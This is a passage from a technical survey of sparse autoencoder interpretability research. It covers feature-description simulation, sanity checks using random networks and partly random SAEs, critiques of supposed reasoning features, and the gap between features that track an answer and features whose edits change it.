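Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, made neither concession and simulated every feature. They used Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and replaced part of its sixth layer with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

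Inserting the transcoder with its real features raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on only 25% of the data. Simulating all the features raised it to that of a version trained on 10–15%. Setting the transcoder's output to zero raised the loss about as much as simulation did, so a simulator that always predicted that every feature was inactive, whatever its description, would have done almost as well. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results.

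The average specificity was around 80%, which would mean about 6,500 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose kept only the 32 strongest predictions, but with the raw values, Pythia still performed as if it had barely been trained. They therefore used quantile normalization, which keeps the order of a feature's predicted values but changes the values so that the feature is active as often and as strongly as it really is.

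Suppose a feature fires on one token in ten, at a strength of 6. The simulator predicts activity on four tokens and gives the correct token its second-highest prediction. Before normalization, it has one correct detection and three false alarms. Normalization changes the highest prediction to 6 and the rest to 0, which leaves one false alarm and no correct detection. Paulo and Belrose found the same trade-off; specificity rose and sensitivity fell sharply.

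Better calibration might help somewhat. When the researchers matched the predictions to the real distribution of activations on the test texts, the rewritten model did better than the one with zeros. They expect a larger calibration sample to have a similar effect, but checking this would have taken too much compute. Simulating one token in each of 10,000 texts had already taken about 327 million predictions, whereas the transcoder needs very little compute to calculate the real values.

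Features with high detection scores had better sensitivity and specificity, and replacing those first did less harm than replacing features at random. These scores are therefore some guide to which descriptions are better, but a good score is far from sufficient for a description to replace its feature.

Some features may be impossible to describe this way. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The July 2024 post describes a similar feature that promotes gendered pronouns. To predict when it fires, the simulator would have to work out whether the model under study was about to favour such a pronoun, which requires a prediction about the model's computation as well as the text.

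### Whether newer descriptions would do better

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full replacement since January 2025, so it is unclear how much better it would work today. Descriptions have improved in ways that should reduce false alarms. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write more precise descriptions, discusses a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Passages written to fit that label did not activate the feature, while passages about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Narrower descriptions like these would make a simulator much less likely to report the features wrongly, but two hand-picked examples don't show that the descriptions for a whole dictionary are this specific.

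Higher scores on other tests are hard to convert into scores on this one. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), activations simulated from existing labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.43 with the real ones, and some specially trained explainers did better. The 0.43 is not directly comparable with EleutherAI's 0.21, which covered only features already known to be active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates descriptions from the features' directions instead of example passages, but evaluates them by their agreement with filtered Neuronpedia descriptions, so a mistake shared by both would count as a success. Its limitations section distinguishes this agreement from correctness.

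In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead give a language model the activation itself, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

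## Features found in random networks and with random dictionaries

The scores discussed so far all compare descriptions with activations from a trained model. A high score shows that the two agree, but the agreement might not depend on anything the model learned. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they remove the learning, for example by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, and repeat the analysis. If the score stays the same, it doesn't measure what the model learned.

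Bayes' rule makes the reasoning precise. The odds that a feature reflects something learned change as follows:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | learned) / P(score | not learned)

Suppose 60% of features that reflect learning score above 0.8. If 60% of features that don't reflect learning also score above 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1 and such a score is no evidence that a feature reflects learning. If only 6% of them did, the same score would multiply the odds that a feature reflects learning by ten.

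*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this kind of test well known. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When the researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Those maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any classifier. Other methods passed because their maps changed.

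Feature analysis involves two trained networks, the language model and the SAE, and researchers have randomized each of them.

### Random weights in the language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, randomized the language model. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several layers of each. They compared five versions of every model, which differ in their embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input) and in their other weights:

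| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | The same |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random numbers every time a token occurs | Learned |

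Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. On the smallest models, however, features from randomized versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

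Reconstruction followed a similar pattern. A common measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

By this measure, too, the randomized models were closer to the trained model than to the control. Another common measure is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It is useless here because a random network already predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction can barely raise its loss.

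The control also helps address a concern from Chen's study of fuzzing, that the layout of the marks reveals the answers. If Llama had relied on the layout, it should have scored well on the control's features too. Its near-chance scores suggest that it needed a real pattern in the text, and that random networks supplied one.

### Where the pattern comes from

These features most likely come from the input. In a fully randomized model, the word "trainers" has a meaningless embedding, but the embedding is the same every time the word occurs, and the layers apply the same random calculation to it. The activations for "trainers" therefore resemble one another, and an SAE can learn a feature specific to that word.

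For example, suppose the embedding of "trainers" is (1, 0) and that of "papers" is (0, 1), and a random layer turns them into (0.5, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0.3). A feature with encoder weights 0.5 and 0.8 gets 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89 on "trainers" and 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.36 on "papers". The encoder sets negative values to zero, so the feature fires only on "trainers". In a real transformer, other words in the passage also affect the result, but each layer adds its output to its input, so much of the original embedding survives.

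Heap and colleagues show a feature of this kind from layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B before training. Its strongest examples concern coaches at a tennis club, task trainers for medical staff, and Asics shoes. Another feature, from a fully randomized model, fires on the same token, "Stark", in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The explainer described this feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that description might conclude that the network had a concept of authority.

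The argument extends beyond single words. If an input x is a sparse sum of directions plus noise, x = Dz + noise, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so the output is still a sparse sum. This is no longer exact in real layers, which also contain nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks, SAEs could often represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. Random networks may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve what is in the input. They leave open which effect matters more. In the control, scores collapsed when tokens no longer had consistent embeddings, which suggests that sparsity alone is not enough for a good description.

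An SAE trained on a random network may thus accurately capture what the network computes, even though the network does very little. "The word trainers" would be a true description of that feature, but its score would not be evidence that the model learned something.

### Measuring how much a feature covers

If random networks mostly yield features for single tokens, a measure of how many different tokens a feature responds to might reveal what the scores miss. Heap and colleagues used entropy:

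H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, in its strongest examples, that falls on token t. If all of it falls on one token, the entropy is zero. If it is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is log 8, or 3 bits.

In trained models, entropy rose from early to later layers, as expected if later layers represent broader ideas. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied covers many different tokens, and nothing in random embeddings would lead an SAE to group them.

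Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction. It was consistently high in the control, where features fired on unrelated tokens. It would also be zero for a feature that fires on "bank" only when the word means the side of a river, although recognizing that meaning requires context. Entropy is more useful alongside the description scores. In randomized models, descriptions tended to score worse for features that covered more tokens. Only trained models had features that covered many tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions, such as a layer 16 feature that responds to numbers in addresses and similar references, whose description scored 0.957.

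Whether random networks resemble trained ones can also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that words often correspond to rare, separate concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily as sparse in the input.

### Random parts in the SAE

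Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- A Frozen Decoder has random feature directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
- A Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
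- A Frozen Encoder has random weights that determine what each feature responds to. The thresholds for firing and the directions still learn.

According to the abstract, the baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is how accurately GPT-4o-mini distinguishes 50 passages that activate a feature from 50 that don't. In sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier on the feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples. In causal editing, they copy feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there.

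The probing and editing results come from different baselines. For one common SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE in every column. The same is true of interpretability. The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88, but only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

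Each baseline is also still partly trained. Sparse probing uses only feature strengths, which the encoder computes, so a Frozen Decoder can learn everything this test measures directly. The test also picks the best feature from a dictionary of 73,728. If one random feature in 10,000 happened to separate positive from negative reviews fairly well, the dictionary would contain about seven such features. Korznikov and colleagues also think that large dictionaries inflate probing scores.

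The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. They calculate that an arbitrary direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random starting point. But a feature can move part of the way towards it. If w is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the feature can become

0.8w + 0.6u

which has length 1, a similarity of 0.8 with w and a similarity of 0.6 with u. It can therefore learn a substantial part of a direction that matters to the model.

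Letting the directions move seems to affect causal editing. As the required similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681, and with completely fixed directions it was 0.562. The first two drops are small compared with the variation between runs, but the last is not. Probing scores stayed between 0.637 and 0.669 throughout. The editing result in the abstract is therefore weaker evidence than the probing result that random directions are enough.

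Results from the other layers and models show another weakness of the editing test. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing leaves every fact the same, so it would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, but its editing score was still 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Where even trained SAEs score this close to 0.5, a near tie may only mean that none of the edits worked well.

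Saying that SAEs with random parts "match" trained ones also overstates some of these results. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance every time, on probing 21 times and on editing 20 times. Each comparison used only three runs, so the remaining cases don't establish that the scores were equal. But the margins were often narrow, and if SAEs with random parts score nearly as well as trained ones on a metric, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE found the right directions.

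### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features, with 20 active at a time, to match. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

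When all the features were equally common, two SAE designs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. When some were much more common than others, the same designs explained 71%. One recovered 225 features (7%) and the other 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common.

The February 2026 preprint gives the recovery rate as 9%, while the abstract of the conference version, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), gives 7–9% for three of four designs. The figures are consistent because the preprint's abstract used the better of its two main results and the later version covers more designs. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active for every input and recovered more of the true ones, so the failure depends partly on the design. On real activations, however, frozen versions of TopK were also competitive with the trained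 one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is specific to the artificial data, but it's also possible that the usual metrics can't detect it.

The artificial test is unusually hard in one respect, because chance overlaps make many inactive features look active. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1, positive or negative. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive feature add up to a random value of around √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then register at 1 or more by chance, twice the number that are active. The same calculation for Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, with 160 active features out of 73,728, gives only about five false signals. The test matches the ratio of features to dimensions in real SAEs, but not the amount of interference. Real features also overlap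 in less random ways, which could make recovery easier or harder. The 9% result is therefore not an estimate for real language models, but the experiment does show that explained variance can be high when most of the features are wrong.

### What equal averages leave open

Equal average scores for trained and random networks show that a metric is weak, but they don't show that the trained model's features are meaningless. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 features from a trained model respond to single words and score 0.9, while 40 respond to broader ideas and score 0.75. In a random network, 80 of 100 features respond to single words and score 0.9, while 20 have no clear pattern and score 0.6. Both sets average 0.84, but only the trained model has features that respond to broader ideas.

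Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs rather than "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A researcher needs other evidence, such as the feature's effect on the model's output, to show that a particular feature reflects learning.

Researchers who work on SAEs have raised similar concerns. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match several of SAEs' apparent successes, such as spotting poor-quality data. They called for stronger baselines but did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

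*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to the frozen baselines, though it cites them as complementary work and doesn't dispute them. It audits six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection for comparing SAEs, and checks whether each test's scores are stable, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with the truth on artificial data.

Two tests did badly. Both remove features related to one concept and measure whether the effect is limited to that concept. In some settings, their scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. One of them also gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even this did not reliably distinguish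 similar SAEs.

Chanin estimates, from a different SAE for the same layer of Gemma, that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 in ordinary sparse probing, or 0.016 in interpretability, before the difference is reliable. By that standard, the frozen baselines' gap of 0.03 in probing could be noise, but their equally large gap in interpretability probably isn't. On artificial data, probing scores rose with the quality of the SAE. But when the classifier could use 16 features, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, even though the match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 (1 is perfect), so similar probing scores can hide real differences. The audit could not check interpretability or causal editing scores against known features, because those tests need real language or a real model.

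Korznikov and colleagues suggest training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and measuring the gap on each metric separately. Researchers can also apply a random baseline to individual features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* does this for a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by stock-market option prices. The usual analysis found five groups of features that appeared consistently across runs. The researchers then changed features one at a time and compared the effects on the forecast with those of changing randomly chosen features. Only the group representing how far an option's fixed price is from the current market price clearly beat its baseline, with an effect about 4.5 times as large. For the other concepts, the effects were no larger than those of random features, even though some could be predicted from the SAE's features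 with moderate success. The network is far simpler than a language model, but the study shows that testing against a random baseline can support some features while rejecting others.

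## Features said to represent reasoning

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2025, several research groups reported finding SAE features behind this ability. Such features could help people monitor how a model reaches its answers, but they are hard to check. No program can decide whether a passage contains reasoning, and a feature might respond to the distinctive style of written reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

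Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested 22 lists of candidates and found no feature that met their criteria. The ICML conference lists the paper under a question, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

### Comparing worked solutions with ordinary text

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by contrastive selection. They run the model on worked solutions and on text without visible reasoning, such as direct answers, and treat the features whose activations differ most as reasoning features. Some groups instead started from a list of words associated with reasoning and picked features that activate on those words or make the model more likely to write them.

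Ma and colleagues measured the difference between the collections with Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the activations vary within each collection. If the collections are the same size, s² is the average of their variances. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

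But worked solutions also contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "let" than ordinary text does. Suppose a feature fires at 10 on the word "wait" and on nothing else, and the word appears in 40% of worked solutions and 2% of web pages. The feature averages 4 on the solutions and 0.2 on the web pages, and s is about 3.6, so d is about 1.05. In the study's 14 main lists, the average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so a feature that detected only "wait" would have looked like an excellent candidate for a reasoning feature.

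A feature that represents only the word "wait" could still change how a model reasons, so steering might not show that the feature was mislabeled as representing reasoning. Amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" may well recheck its work, as the writers of its training texts did.

### Three criteria and 22 lists

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

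- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in worked solutions, such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: it still fires when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

Contrastive selection addresses only specificity. The researchers took worked solutions from two datasets, s1K-1.1 (hard mathematics problems) and General Inquiry (questions from many fields), and ordinary text from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut each text to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100.

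The 14 main lists cover seven layers across three models (Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason), with one list for each of the two datasets at each layer. Six more lists cover three other models. The last two lists use different ranking measures, to check that the results don't depend on Cohen's d.

Many of these candidate features only modestly separate worked solutions from ordinary passages. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 features with the highest AUC averaged 0.667, meaning that a worked solution activated such a feature more strongly than an ordinary passage about two-thirds of the time. Which features ranked highest also depended heavily on the dataset. In the six Gemma 3 layers, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. This overlap is far above chance but low for features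 said to represent reasoning in general.

Cutting the texts to 64 tokens may have affected which features were selected. If the researchers kept the beginning of each solution, many texts would contain the plan for solving a problem but little of the solution itself. A feature for noticing a mistake halfway through would then have had little chance of being selected.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

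To test for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the worked solutions that most strongly activated each candidate feature. They added a few of these tokens to 500 ordinary passages and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of adding the tokens, including putting three at the start, scattering them through the passage and inserting short phrases, and classified each feature by its largest response.

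Adding up the 14 main lists gives 1,400 candidates, with some features counted more than once:

| Response to the added tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the features in each main list responded at least slightly. The researchers call the rest context-dependent. Among the main lists, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with the mathematics dataset had the largest share of context-dependent features, at 55%. In two lists from the older Gemma 2 models, 43% of features responded, and in the two lists that used other ranking measures, 95% and 96% did.

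The abstract describes 45% to 90% of the features as "activating" after the injection, which is too strong for those with small responses. If activations followed a bell curve, a passage with added tokens would activate a feature with a d of 0.2 more strongly than an unaltered passage only about 56% of the time. The 44% of candidates with large responses are better evidence that individual words drive many of these features.

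Averages can also make the added tokens look more effective than they were. In the list where 55% of features were context-dependent, the average activation was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 with the added tokens and 558 on worked solutions. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. The added tokens closed 94% of the gap in averages but only 36% of the gap in medians, so they did not reproduce the usual response to a worked solution.

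Part of the effect could come from the added tokens disrupting the passage, because the comparison passages had nothing added. Adding tokens associated with a different feature would have controlled for this. A feature may also respond to a word because it represents what the word means. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should fire if someone inserts the bridge's name into a recipe, but this wouldn't prove that it detects only the name. Researchers would also need to test the feature on text that expresses the same meaning in other words.

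### Counterexamples written by another model

Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to create such text for the context-dependent features. They gave Gemini a feature's top tokens and some worked solutions that activated the feature, and Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the pattern but that it judged to involve no reasoning. It also paraphrased the worked solutions to avoid the pattern while keeping their reasoning.

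The researchers ran the model under study on both sets. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the feature's maximum on the original solutions. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives, and then judged from all the results whether the feature represented reasoning.

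Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fired on a solution in which the writer says they need to consider how many marbles Olivia has at first, and then how many more she finds. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to". One of its false positives begins:

"First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner."

One of its false negatives solves the marble problem, but begins:

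"Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally."

The paraphrase contains the same calculation as the original, adding two marbles to get nine, but the feature barely activated on it. Together, the two texts are strong evidence that this feature responds to a phrase rather than the arithmetic.

Gemini classified none of the 248 context-dependent features tested from the main lists as genuine reasoning features. It classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. It also found no genuine reasoning features among the 126 features tested from the other eight lists. Many features responded to phrases that announce a plan or to formal academic wording.

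Some of the false positives are less convincing than the one about the table. For another feature, Gemini wrote a passage in which someone works out whether their car tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and comparing the tyres with it. This counts as text without reasoning, though many people would call it simple reasoning. The paraphrases are often better evidence because they contain explicit calculations that do not activate the feature.

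The search also doesn't show how common the errors are. A feature with three failures could be wrong most of the time or only on unusual phrasings. Researchers could make the result easier to interpret by applying the same procedure to a positive control, a feature with strong independent evidence for its meaning. If Gemini rejected that feature too, the failure of all the reasoning candidates would be less informative.

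### Testing descriptions on near misses

Two of the same researchers had already used difficult counterexamples to test descriptions of features in general. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They test descriptions with sentences that resemble those that activate the feature but don't activate it.

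Suppose a feature fires only on the phrase "First, I need to" but is described as "step-by-step reasoning". If that description fits all the activating sentences and one in 100 random others, its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. If researchers replace the random sentences with ten that solve similar problems without the phrase, and six of them fit the description, specificity falls from 99% to 40% and balanced accuracy to 70%.

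The similarity-based test exposed biases in existing interpretation methods. To write better descriptions, the researchers introduced a format with separate components and a procedure that refines a description by exploring alternatives in a branching tree. These changes improved the descriptions, but describing feature 4010 more accurately would only mean stating that it detects a phrase, and that would not make the feature any more useful for studying reasoning.

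### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues suggest a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour fixed phrases. They write an activation on reasoning text as

h = av + bg

The direction v is a cue shared by every solution, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g is the content, which varies between solutions, and b sets its strength. The content is normally distributed with equal variance in each of m directions, and its average squared length is 1. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The dictionary contains them all, so it could rebuild the activation perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty.

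With the penalty, the best strength z for a component of size x makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is already closer than that. If λ is 0.2, every component moves towards zero by up to 0.1.

Let a and b both be 1. The cue has a single component of size 1, which shrinks to 0.9, so it keeps 0.9² = 81% of its energy, or squared length. The content has the same average energy but divides it among many components. With 100 directions, a typical component is about 0.1, so the penalty removes most of them completely. The theorem limits the share of the content's energy that survives, on average, to

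2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. An exact expression in the proof gives even lower values:

| Directions that share the content | Typical size of a component | Upper limit on energy kept | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. With ten active features and content spread over 1,000 directions, such an SAE could keep at most 17% of the content's energy on average. This loss differs from feature absorption, which arises when one property implies another.

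The result depends on the content being spread evenly. If each solution instead used only four of the 900 directions, at a strength of 0.5 each, the content's energy would still be 1, but each component would shrink only to 0.4, and the SAE would keep 4 × 0.4² = 64% of that energy. SAE researchers generally hope that activations have a few strong components like this on any given token, but whether reasoning does is an empirical question.

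The proof also holds when the fixed direction doesn't represent a word. If a model used the same direction every time it checked an earlier step, the SAE would keep that direction just as well. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE might lose varied content, but only experiments such as the injections and paraphrases can show that the surviving features follow phrases. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for those experiments, and note that it doesn't describe how an SAE learns its dictionary.

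### The case for reasoning features

The evidence for reasoning features comes largely from steering. Ma and colleagues describe earlier studies in which amplifying these features made models reason at greater length and with more confidence. They accept these studies as strong evidence that SAEs find directions that separate reasoning-style text from other text, and that the features can be useful for interventions. But they object to the further claim that one of these features represents the reasoning itself.

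The researchers' steering experiment does little to settle whether these features represent reasoning. They amplified the top three features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, by adding twice each feature's highest observed activation. On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the model solved eight without steering and six, three and eight, respectively, with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

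The abstract calls these changes minimal, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. Steering the features clearly affected the output, but steering this strong could harm a model's answers whatever the features represent. Better scores would not have proved that the features represent reasoning, because making a model write certain words or continue for longer can also improve its results. Determining whether a feature contributes to reasoning or only correlates with it requires other experiments.

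*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) avoids this dispute by using contrastive selection more modestly. It starts from a reward signal and ranks features by how much their average activation differs between two classes of examples. One feature it examines responds to mathematical tokens such as "matrix" and "theta". Another responds to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", but also to common function words, so the paper treats its interpretation as tentative. It presents both as named features that a practitioner can inspect, and explicitly does not claim that they cause reasoning.

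The criteria Ma and colleagues chose could also reject features that matter. Semantic invariance is a demanding criterion. Tian and colleagues found that many SAE features miss passages very similar to the ones that activate them, so a feature might fail to activate on a paraphrase because it is unreliable, not because it detects a particular phrase. Ma and colleagues describe their definition as intentionally strict, and they don't rule out features that respond to a mixture of phrasing and reasoning.

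The criteria also assume that a text either contains reasoning or doesn't, whereas a reasoning feature is supposed to reflect what the model computes. A model may read a finished solution without working through the problem itself. It may also start preparing to continue a plan when it reads "First, I need to wipe the table", even though the passage poses no problem. If the model had learned to treat such phrases as signals to begin planning, a feature that detects them could be part of how it reasons. The experiments count against calling this feature "reasoning", but they don't show that the model could reason equally well without it.

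Single features may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread across many features, or encoded in a way that no single direction captures. For example, a model might represent "checking an earlier step" by activating one feature for a number already mentioned and another for comparison. Each feature would also activate on its own in texts without any checking, so it would fail the counterexample test, but the combination might pass. Studying only the top 100 features in each list, one at a time, would miss the combination.

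*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) changes the unit in a different way, by training SAEs on chunks of text instead of individual tokens. This may suit reasoning better, since an argument usually takes more than one token. The paper tests each feature's description on four passages that activate the feature and four that don't, each 128 tokens long. If p is the sensitivity and q the specificity, the score is

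2pq / (p + q)

A description that fits every passage scores zero, whereas balanced accuracy would give it 0.5. But with four inactive passages, the test can detect only large errors. A high score could distinguish reasoning from its usual phrasing only if some of those passages used the same phrases without the reasoning.

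## Features that track an answer and features that change it

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used a measure of statistical importance to pick 39 sparse autoencoder features whose activity tracked the answers of Google's Gemma 2 9B to prompts about national languages. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activation only a quarter as much as removing the top-ranked one.

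The 23rd feature had therefore been suppressing the answer, which nobody could have known just from seeing that it was active. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required a contrast in favour of their own method, and it was the only case that qualified. It illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

### Why ordinary prompts don't settle the effect of an edit

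Researchers often find features by checking which ones are more active when some property is present, then edit those features to change what the model does. Guo and colleagues argue that these checks cannot, in general, predict the effects of the edits. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds to the activations they produce, but an edit can produce activations of a different kind.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every natural prompt, and the model's output always equals them too. The model could be computing

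output = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂)

with any value of k, because the part in brackets is zero on every natural prompt. Now someone steers the model by adding 1 to x₁ alone:

| k | What the model computes | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | +1 |
| −1 | x₂ | 0 |
| −5 | 5x₂ − 4x₁ | −4 |

All three models would produce the same activations and outputs on natural prompts, so we can't determine the size or direction of the effect from that data. Correlations, differences between group averages and linear probes all use the same data, so they have this limitation too, as would any more sophisticated statistic.

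Natural prompts may still vary the two numbers separately. However, each group of comparable prompts in the study's evaluation data contained at most 11 prompts, so their activations could differ along at most ten independent directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger sample would probably cover more of the edit, but researchers who have the model's weights don't need to rely on natural variation.

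### Estimating the effect from the gradient

The gradient of an output gives its rate of change as each number in the activation increases slightly. Multiplying each of these rates by the change that an edit makes to the corresponding number, and adding up the results, gives an estimate of the edit's effect:

estimated effect = average over prompts of Σ Δᵢ · ∂F/∂hᵢ

Here F is the log-probability of the answer and Δ is the change in the activation h. One backward pass through the model, as in training, gives the gradient for a prompt. Researchers already used this shortcut, called attribution patching.

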